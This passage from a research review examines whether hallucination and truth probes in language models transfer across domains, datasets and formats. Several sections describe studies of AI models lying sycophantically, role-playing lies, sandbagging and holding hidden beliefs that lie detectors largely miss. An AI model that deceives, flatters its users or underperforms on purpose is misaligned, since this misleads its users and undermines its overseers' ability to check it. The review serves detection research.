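The gap that Vaddi and Vaddi found, from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains, is an average over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It hides large differences between the tasks:

| Domain | Task | Trained on this domain | Trained on another domain, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Legal | Choose one of five legal holdings | 0.796 | 0.597 |
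| Financial | Classify the sentiment of a text | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | Answer four-option school questions | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Moral | Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Say whether code has a vulnerability | 0.585 | 0.515 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains of knowledge. But a model that calls a neutral sentence positive, or misses a flaw in some code, has misclassified something and may not have made anything up. Failure to transfer between trivia and these tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether hallucinations have a common sign. The code classifiers also barely work on code itself, so they are unlikely to transfer to other domains.

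The gap between within-domain and cross-domain scores remains even without the financial, moral and code tasks. In Vaddi and Vaddi's matrix, scores for the legal, science and trivia questions average 0.820 within a domain and 0.615 across domains. Transfer between law and science averages 0.710, but transfer between either of these and trivia averages only 0.568. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share a kind of logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both tasks are multiple-choice. With Mistral-7B, the classifier trained on legal questions scored 0.873 on science and 0.351 on trivia.

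Results within a single domain also suggest that transfer depends on question format. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on neuron activations using four medical datasets, two with multiple-choice exam questions and two with yes/no questions about research. For Llama-3.1-8B, transfer averaged about 0.80 between datasets with the same format and 0.63 between datasets with different formats. The pattern was less clear in the other three models, where detectors transferred poorly even between the two exam datasets.

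Format may also explain why some of Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers scored far below 0.5 on a new domain, such as 0.256 for the Phi-3.5-mini classifier transferred from legal to moral questions. They take this as evidence that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. But if a model answers "acceptable" too often, that answer will be wrong more often than the alternative, and neurons that only encode which answer it gave will predict its errors. On another task, the same neurons could easily predict correct answers.

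The study's method also differs from the original's. Its version of CETT doesn't divide by the length of the block's output, and it doesn't restrict the training data to questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Some test sets have as few as 26 items, so individual cells of the matrix are unreliable.

Probes can also transfer poorly when every error is a real fabrication. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had models write academic references from memory and checked each field, such as the authors or the year. With Qwen2.5-32B, probes on whole hidden states scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. This is better evidence for separate signals, although each probe was trained on only one kind of text, such as names or digits, which may be why it failed on the other fields.

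Vaddi and Vaddi repeated their within-domain tests after telling the models to think step by step. The average AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.806. In six of the 30 combinations of model and domain, the model gave identical answers under both instructions, so the results were the same. Detection improved in 18 of the other 24 and got worse in six. On trivia, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 for Mistral-7B and fell from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama-3.1-8B.

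The number of selected neurons changed as well, from 131 to 55 in one case and from 71 to 171 in another. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that step-by-step prompting moves the signal to different neurons. But the selection is unstable even when the prompt stays the same. They retrained each classifier with five random seeds and compared the selected sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

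The mean was 0.467, which means that two sets of equal size share about 64% of their neurons. Changing the seed alone therefore replaces more than a third of them.

### Good transfer with different neurons

Cavus and colleagues kept to factual questions and got much better transfer. They trained classifiers for Gemma 3 4B on three question-answering sets, again using questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. These are the AUROCs:

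| Training set | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Natural Questions | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The classifiers average 0.827 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.726 on the others, a gap less than half the size of Vaddi and Vaddi's. The BioASQ classifier is the best on its own dataset and the worst elsewhere, which suggests that it partly relies on something specific to BioASQ. As in the original study, there is no comparison with confidence, so the signal that transfers could be mostly confidence.

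The selected neurons overlap much less than these scores suggest. In the runs that Cavus and colleagues compared, the classifiers used ten neurons for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for Natural Questions. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, and TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared one. BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none, yet a classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.809 on BioASQ.

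Both results are possible if many neurons carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have identical CETT values. The classifier's prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 2, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ whether the weights are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. Tiny differences in the data can therefore decide which neuron the classifier keeps. It might keep the first when trained on one dataset and the second when trained on another. The two selections would not overlap, but each classifier would work on both datasets.

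A penalty on squared weights, known as L2, spreads the weight across similar neurons because it is $4\lambda$ for weights of 2 and 0 but only $2\lambda$ for 1 and 1. When Cavus and colleagues refitted their classifiers with this penalty, at most a quarter of the H-neurons from any dataset were still among the top-ranked neurons. They also found that 19 of the 22 H-neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for only about half the variance in the other, so these neurons are not exact copies.

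Tests with random neurons give stronger evidence that the information is widespread. In each of Vankadaru and colleagues' four models, 500 random neurons from the best layer scored within 0.007 of the best selected set. Selection helped mainly when sets had fewer than about 50 neurons. The sets in Gao and colleagues' comparison with random neurons were so small that a random set would probably miss the signal, even if thousands of other neurons carried it.

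Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested whether neurons selected on one dataset are useful on another when the classifier is retrained. They ranked neurons on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, then trained new classifiers on TriviaQA using the top-ranked neurons. In sets of 4 to 256, the top-ranked neurons beat random neurons from the same layers for all three models, most clearly in the smallest sets. Some neurons are therefore more informative than others on both datasets. But because the classifiers learned new weights, this doesn't show that high activity in a given neuron means the same thing on both.

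This kind of redundancy extends beyond hallucination. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) finds that small random sets of neurons can reveal whether a sentence is grammatical, and *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports similar results for image models.

### What neuron overlap can prove

TriviaQA and BioASQ share four selected neurons. This is not a coincidence, because random sets of the same sizes, ten and eight, drawn from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. But the shared neurons may track confidence or difficulty, which predict errors in both datasets.

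Low overlap proves much less, because the same procedure often selects different neurons from the same dataset. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap between datasets with the overlap between repeated fits on one dataset. When Cavus and colleagues refitted their classifiers on resampled data, the mean Jaccard overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.69 for BioASQ. The overlap between the two datasets was 0.29, which suggests some real difference, but with sets this small, one more shared neuron would have raised it to 0.38. Vaddi and Vaddi don't report the overlap between domains, so their only evidence that the domains use different neurons is the failure to transfer.

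Chen and colleagues made their selection more stable by fitting the classifier to 20 random halves of the data and keeping only neurons that it selected more than 60% of the time. But this can discard useful neurons. If two neurons are interchangeable and the classifier selects each half the time, neither meets the threshold.

Researchers can also compare what sets of neurons encode instead of which neurons they contain. Vankadaru and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to do this at two token positions. This measure is close to 1 when the same pairs of examples produce similar activations in both sets of neurons. The top 50 neurons at the two positions had a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.03, but the alignment between the top 500 was 0.86 to 0.95. The measure reflects everything the neurons encode, including the topic of the question, so high alignment doesn't establish that the hallucination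 signal is the same.

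## Deciding what a failed or successful transfer shows

Probes trained on one dataset often fail on another, while probes trained on many datasets often work on all of them. A small calculation shows why we can't safely infer from the failures that there is no shared signal, or from the successes that there is one.

### A shared signal that barely transfers

Suppose hidden states vary randomly around their average, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. False statements are centred on zero in every domain. True statements in domain A are shifted by 1 along an axis that all domains share and by 3 along an axis that only A uses. True statements in domains B and C have the same shared shift, plus a shift of 3 along a separate axis for each domain.

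A difference-of-means probe scores statements by their position along the direction $w$ that runs from the average false statement to the average true one. If true statements in the test domain are shifted by $s$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot s}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With the shared axis listed first, training on A gives $w = (1, 3, 0, 0)$. On A itself, $w \cdot s$ is 10 and the score is $\Phi(2.24)$, or 0.99. On B, where $s = (1, 0, 3, 0)$, $w \cdot s$ is only 1 and the score is $\Phi(0.22)$, or 0.59. Training on equal amounts of A and B averages their shifts.

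| Probe | Direction | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Shared axis alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trained on A and B | (1, 1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Trained on A and B, if no shared axis existed | (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The probe trained on A scores 0.59 on B, although a probe using only the shared axis would score 0.76. The trained probe puts most of its weight on the axis specific to A, because A's true and false statements differ most along it. The directions learned from A and B have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, so they look almost unrelated.

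High scores from a probe trained jointly on domains A and B don't show that the domains share an axis. The probe scores 0.95 on both, but it would still score 0.93 on both without a shared axis, by adding two domain-specific directions together. Only a test on domain C, which neither probe was trained on, can show whether there is a shared signal, and even there the score rises only from 0.50 without a shared axis to 0.62 with one.

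Adding training domains makes the test more sensitive. With $k$ domains, each domain's own axis gets a weight of $3/k$, so the shared axis matters more as $k$ grows. A probe trained on nine domains would score 0.84 on those nine and 0.69 on a new one, and both scores approach 0.76 as more domains are added. If there were no shared axis, the score on a new domain would stay at 0.50 for any number of training domains.

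Good transfer between two datasets can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography told by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the same prompt template produced the lies in all three subjects, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying. *Rift* acknowledges this and suggests a stricter test in which the probe is trained on lies elicited one way and tested on lies elicited another way.

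### Statements containing "not"

Early research on truth directions ran into this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA's probes for Meta's LLaMA-30b and got accuracies of 0.69 to 0.97 on unseen subjects. On negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes' accuracy was 0.37 to 0.41, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 0.53 to 0.60.

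Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in the training data. It could be "true and contains no negation", for example, or "true and commonly believed". More varied data can eliminate some of these candidates but not all of them, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be verifiable and widely accepted.

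Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a stronger case for a truth direction by using simpler data. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on statements about topics such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than guessing on some of the other datasets, especially those where false statements tend to be likelier than true ones. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. The truth probes must therefore have used more than text likelihood.

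They also changed hidden states to see whether the direction affects what the model outputs. In LLaMA-2-13B, they took a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations and added it to the hidden states of false Spanish translations. This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way from its usual verdict on false translations to its usual verdict on true ones. Subtracting the direction from true translations moved the verdict 97% of the way back. However, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text moved the verdicts 70% and 54% of the way in the same two tests, so much of the effect may not be specific to truth.

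Negation remained a problem in these data too, because at some layers the statements about cities and their negations separated along roughly perpendicular directions. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that uses two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

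$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$, but negated statements separate along $t_G - t_P$. The agreement between the two is

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

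If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are perpendicular, and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracies below 0.5. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

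In this case, transfer failed even though there was a direction that more varied data could recover. Bürger and colleagues report that it also worked beyond the simple statements, with a linear classifier reaching 93.8% accuracy on 52 scenarios where the model itself produced the lies. But they knew that negation was causing the failure, whereas nobody has listed the features that separate one hallucination dataset from another.

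### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific truth directions across a much wider range of material. They distinguished five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
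- ethical, meaning whether people generally accept an action as right

Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. Three existing benchmarks covered insider trading, role-played lying and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

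With Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five truth types transferred well to the others, with a score of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth. The two new types of lying were the exception, with scores of about 0.55, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on these too.

That joint probe must use something besides literal truth. True statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data, so a probe that tracked only whether a statement was true would rank those examples in reverse. The joint probe may detect whether a response departs from what the prompt calls for, or it may combine truth with features of the prompt.

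The relation between types of lie also changes during training. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes' weights more tightly.

### Comparing directions

Low cosine similarity between two probes' directions does not establish that they detect different things. In Ying and colleagues' data, ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with nearly perfect transfer. The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so differences in the remaining dimensions could make the similarity low even if the probes agreed along the main ones. The average similarity of 0.12 that Lee and colleagues found between hallucination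 datasets is therefore weak evidence for separate types of hallucination.

Ying and colleagues use an adjusted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to dimensions along which the test data vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test domain. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

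The close fit is less surprising than it looks. The expression is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, with the covariance of the scores in the numerator and the product of their standard deviations in the denominator. A probe trained on the test domain separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so agreeing with that probe is nearly the same as agreeing with the labels, which is what AUROC measures. The calculation also needs labelled data from the test domain to train the second probe, so it can't predict whether a detector will work in an unlabelled domain.

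### Erasing and steering

Ying and colleagues then tried to separate more general directions from more specific ones by erasing directions in turn. In one experiment, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. After removing these directions and others shared by several domains, they trained probes on each domain separately. Most of the remaining directions worked well on their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

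In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes for the other domains. These probes still worked perfectly on their own domains, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. To explain the pattern, they fitted a model that divides the truth signal among every possible group of domains. It assigned most of the signal to groups of three to six domains, and comparatively little to a direction shared by all domains or to directions used by only one.

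This is good evidence for partial sharing, but weaker evidence for a fully general direction. The directions that worked everywhere came from joint training, so they could be sums of more specific ones, as in the last row of the worked example.

A steering experiment gives some support to that interpretation. Ying and colleagues used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to measure the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, or the ratio itself by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the log by 0.07. Both effects are small, and neither reliably changed which answer was more probable. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones,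 useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

### Domains left out of training

Ying and colleagues do not report how well the joint probe detects falsehoods in a domain left out of training entirely, which is the test the worked example requires. Their cross-validation held out only some statements from each domain. The steering experiment used new questions, but it measured control rather than detection. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

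When Liu and colleagues trained probes on 41 datasets and left out entire types of task, the probes were still about 70% accurate on those tasks. The probes could not have done this by combining directions specific to the training tasks, but they could have relied on a shortcut in the supplied answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that joint training also helped across five datasets, mostly of questions and answers. Probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others, while probes trained jointly on several datasets scored between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The higher scores are evidence of a shared signal only if the test dataset was left out of training. Otherwise, they could come from a sum of dataset-specific directions. The probes also clearly beat measures of the model's uncertainty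 on TruthfulQA's misconceptions but only matched them on ordinary questions. Much of what the probes detect on ordinary questions could therefore be confidence.

Varied test data has not been enough to show that lie detectors generalise. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four detectors on 31 open-weight models, using prompts that gave the models many different reasons to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The paper then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse, and only a judge that read the models' written reasoning remained strong. The judge had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

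### Layers, tasks and instructions

A probe can also miss a shared direction because it reads the wrong layer or because the prompt doesn't require the model to assess the statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the layer, the task and the instructions in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They began with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then added negation, pairs of facts, counting and arithmetic.

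In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the simple statements was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, because it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. It transferred well in the middle layers. The change follows the relative strength of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing. Someone who examined only layer 7 would have wrongly concluded that the model has no general truth direction for these statements.

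Even in later layers, probes failed to transfer to tasks that require the model to keep track of intermediate results. One task used statements about how many cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the signal was there but the first probe hardly detected it. The failure on arithmetic with three operations is harder to interpret, because with one of the prompts even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the calculations. If a model can't distinguish correct equations from incorrect ones, there is no such distinction for a probe to detect.

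Instructions also changed the results. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Poulis and colleagues measured this with ordinary cosine similarity, which could overstate the difference, but transfer scores changed too. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements without instructions, but their scores averaged 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness.

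Longer prompts cause similar problems. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations unless the lie came at the very end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results considerably.

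For contextual hallucination, the effect of a source text matters most. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context changes how a model's hidden states represent the truth of a statement. A probe could therefore fail on summaries because a long article shifts its scores, even if the model represents unsupported claims the same way as other falsehoods.

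### False statements and invented answers

Most of this work concerns statements the model can recognise as true or false. Marks and Tegmark chose facts their models were very likely to know, and they excluded correct question answering and deception from their definition of truth. In sycophantic lying, the model has already given a different answer. When DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday for Adam Kalai, it probably had not learned the correct date. A truth direction might detect a hallucination that conflicts with something the model learned, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to detect one that does not. It may also classify a misconception from the training data as true.

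Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third category for statements that a model has too little information to accept or reject. They define a statement $\phi$ as "neither" when the model's knowledge $K$ gives too little support both to it and to its negation:

$$P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta \quad \text{and} \quad P(\neg\phi \mid K) < \xi$$

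where $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are thresholds. This is much closer to ungrounded generation than falsehood is. To create examples, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let probes trained only on true and false statements abstain when uncertain, but the probes often confidently classified these inventions as true or false. The probes also transferred poorly between the three subjects. A method that trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and searched the whole sentence for the most informative tokens, did better both on the subject it was trained on and on the others. Its directions for true and false were not opposites, whereas a single axis from falsehood to truth would make them so.

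The third category suggests that models represent missing knowledge differently from known falsehood, so a good truth probe could still detect hallucinations poorly. However, the models were given the invented statements rather than generating them, and the made-up names may be recognisable by their unusual spelling. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that such statements need further validation as examples of missing knowledge. Claims about people with ordinary names whom a model has learned nothing about, such as Brenda Johnston, would be a harder test, especially if the model generated the claims itself.

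## Testing transfer between missing evidence and missing knowledge

A claim can lack support because the source text doesn't contain it or because the model never learned it. If ungrounded generation has a single internal sign, a detector trained on one case should also work on the other.

Moving a detector between two quiz datasets is an easier test. Neither quiz supplies a source, and in both, the model tends to be wrong when it has low confidence and the subject is obscure, so a probe that tracks obscurity or confidence will transfer. A source text weakens this link because a model can copy the right answer about someone it has never encountered. Some detectors need a source, so their transfer to quizzes can't be tested. Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP, for example, scores an answer partly by how much the model used the source.

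A failure to transfer is also harder to interpret, because adding a passage changes the prompt's length and format. The labels can mislead, because a true fact recalled from memory still counts as a contextual hallucination if the passage doesn't support it. Closed-book errors also don't always come from missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model had to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists. For 61% of the questions it got wrong, it could correctly answer separate questions about the deciding facts. A clean test needs questions whose answers are in neither the passage nor the model's memory.

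### A probe for news summaries

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect contextual hallucination from the hidden states of observer models, which read text written by another model. The observer reads an article followed by a summary, and the probe uses the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. For two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, a GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary with either an accurate sentence or one containing a made-up detail. They also built ContraTales, a set of short stories whose endings either fit the story or contradict it, for example by having a bald character go for a haircut.

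With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe's F1 score was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.97 on XSum and 0.75 on ContraTales. If half the ContraTales endings are contradictions, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so 0.75 is modest. The largest observer, Gemma-2-27B, reached 0.84 on ContraTales. Even GPT-2-small, which is much smaller and older, reached 0.78 on CNN/Daily Mail. In models of different sizes, scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, which O'Neill and colleagues take as support for a single direction. But each model had its own probe, so the results show that the signal appears at similar depths, not that the models share a direction.

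A probe trained on either news dataset lost little accuracy on the other, whereas a detector based on word overlap with the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences for both datasets under the same instructions, so the probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's false sentences by their style. The comparison methods all use the source, so they don't isolate this effect. A classifier that read only the summaries would show how well the false sentences can be detected from their wording alone. The researchers acknowledge that artificial errors may inflate the news scores, but think the ContraTales results reduce this concern. However, the probe performs much worse on ContraTales, and the transfer test covers only news.

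They also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They added it at different strengths to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B at the start of each summary, and GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries at each strength. At the largest positive strength, the hallucination rate was 86% and repetition was below 5%. At the largest negative strength, hallucination fell to 35%, but repetition rose to 84%.

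A repetitive summary makes few new claims, so there are fewer chances for hallucination. The direction may therefore separate repetition from novelty rather than supported claims from unsupported ones. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, repetitive ones consistently scored lowest, which fits this explanation. Novelty is a useful warning sign in a summary, but in a closed-book answer almost every fact is absent from the prompt, whether right or wrong.

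None of these experiments tests whether the observer can judge a claim without a source. The observers in *Grounding Probes* read RAGTruth answers, which contain natural errors instead of artificial ones, but those answers also come with sources.

### Questions that cannot be answered

Other work on missing evidence uses unanswerable questions. Researchers pair a question with a passage that lacks the answer, then train a probe to distinguish these pairs from answerable ones before the model finishes its reply, and often before it starts.

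A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score whether the model then invents an answer or declines, so it can detect that a question has no answer but not that a particular answer is unsupported. Suppose a model invents answers to 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and declines the other 40, then hallucinates on 20 of 100 answerable questions. A perfect detector of unanswerable questions would flag 60 of the 80 hallucinated replies and 40 of the 120 sound ones. As a hallucination detector, its AUROC would be only (1 + 0.75 − 0.33)/2, or 0.71.

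Orgad and colleagues compared a probe at the end of the question with their probe on the answer, using ordinary questions. With Mistral-7b-instruct, the question probe scored 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on arithmetic, while the answer probe scored 0.85 and 0.92. Much of the signal is therefore available before the model answers, but a good deal appears only with the answer.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found early evidence that models represent that a question is unanswerable even when they invent an answer. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. When the prompt didn't mention that they could decline, the models seldom did, and their F1 scores for recognising unanswerable questions were between 0.06 and 0.46. Probes on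 the hidden state at the first generated token scored between 0.76 and 0.90.

Flagging every question would score 0.67 on SQuAD, 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.57 on MuSiQue, so the probes' 0.86 to 0.87 on Natural Questions is only a small improvement. Probes transferred to another dataset scored lower than on the dataset they were trained on, but well above probes on the model's first layer. The first-layer probes are a weak baseline because that layer represents only the current token, not the rest of the prompt.

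The information does influence behaviour. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from the hidden states of one model, Flan-UL2, its F1 score for recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 0.50 to 0.31. All three datasets supply a passage with each question, and the researchers left questions without a passage to future work.

### Three reasons for having no answer

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared questions that are unanswerable for different reasons. The mathematics problems in SUM and UMWP lack information needed to solve them, the passages in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue lack the answer, and the questions in SelfAware and KUQ have answers nobody knows, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" They trained probes on the last token of the prompt in six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged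 to the other datasets.

| Transfer | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Between SUM and UMWP | 0.77–0.97 |
| Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen with four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen with six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between mathematics and MuSiQue, layer chosen with six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
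| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transfer reliably between datasets when the information is missing from the same place. Transfer between mathematics and reading varies widely, partly because of the choice of layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer where probes performed best on average on the datasets they were trained on. They later added MuSiQue and KUQ to the original four datasets, which changed the average and moved the chosen layer in three models. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, it moved from layer 20 to 29. The lowest transfer score between the mathematics problems and SQuAD questions fell from 0.66 to 0.38, even though the problems and questions were the same.

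With so many possible layers and datasets, researchers could easily settle on the combination that gives the result they expect. Kamiński and colleagues therefore wrote a decision rule for each main analysis before running it, and saved the rule in version control, which timestamps every change to a project's files. For the first transfer test, they decided to call a model's signals separate if either of two conditions held:

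- the average transfer score was 0.65 or lower
- the average transfer score was at least 0.20 below the average score on the training datasets

Four of the six models met the rule, two of them narrowly. When the researchers chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset, all six models met it.

The timestamps prove only that the rule was fixed in advance, not that it was a good one, and the researchers kept the record themselves. In the main analysis, average transfer scores were between 0.72 and 0.83, so every model that met the rule did so because of the size of the drop. In Granite-4.1-8b, for instance, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.72. The 0.72 average includes the easier transfer between the two mathematics sets, but it is still far enough above chance to suggest that the signals are partly shared.

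The added datasets also complicated the result for questions that nobody can answer. Probes trained on SelfAware had failed to transfer to SUM, which suggested a separate signal for such questions, and KUQ could have helped confirm it. But SelfAware and KUQ both take their answerable questions from ordinary trivia collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so a classifier based on word counts scores 0.94 on either. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word counts could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose in every model, to between 0.53 and 0.80. At least part of the original failure therefore probably came from probes learning vocabulary. The researchers leave open whether a separate signal exists.

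They also trained probes on all but one kind of question and tested them on the remaining kind. The probes scored 0.94 on SQuAD, 0.78 on mathematics and 0.81 on SelfAware with Gemma-4-31B, and 0.87, 0.67 and 0.68 with Ministral-3-8B. These scores are optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on the held-out data, but they suggest that different kinds of unanswerable questions have something in common.

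That common signal doesn't transfer to every format. Kamiński and colleagues applied the same probes to conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time. In three of the four models tested, probes in the middle and late layers scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at detecting whether the user had given enough information yet.

### From passages to memory

These experiments compare gaps in the prompt with gaps in human knowledge. Few studies test a detector on both gaps in the prompt and gaps in the model's own memory.

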